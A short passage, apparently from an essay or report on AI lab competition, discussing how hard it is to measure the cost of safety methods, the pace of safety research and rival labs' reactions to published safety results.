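The safety tax is the easiest of these to measure, because a lab can train or run the same system with and without a method and compare the costs. Publishing the results would show rivals what adopting the method would cost them.

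The speed of safety progress is much harder to measure. Gan had to fit it to a forecasting group's judgement rather than to measurements of alignment research.

Rivals' responses are hard to measure because labs often speed up for other reasons. Ding recommends comparing what a rival does after a warning with its earlier plans for compute and releases, and separating defensive work from new capability research. Labs could make this comparison possible by giving their schedules to an independent evaluator before they publish a major safety result.
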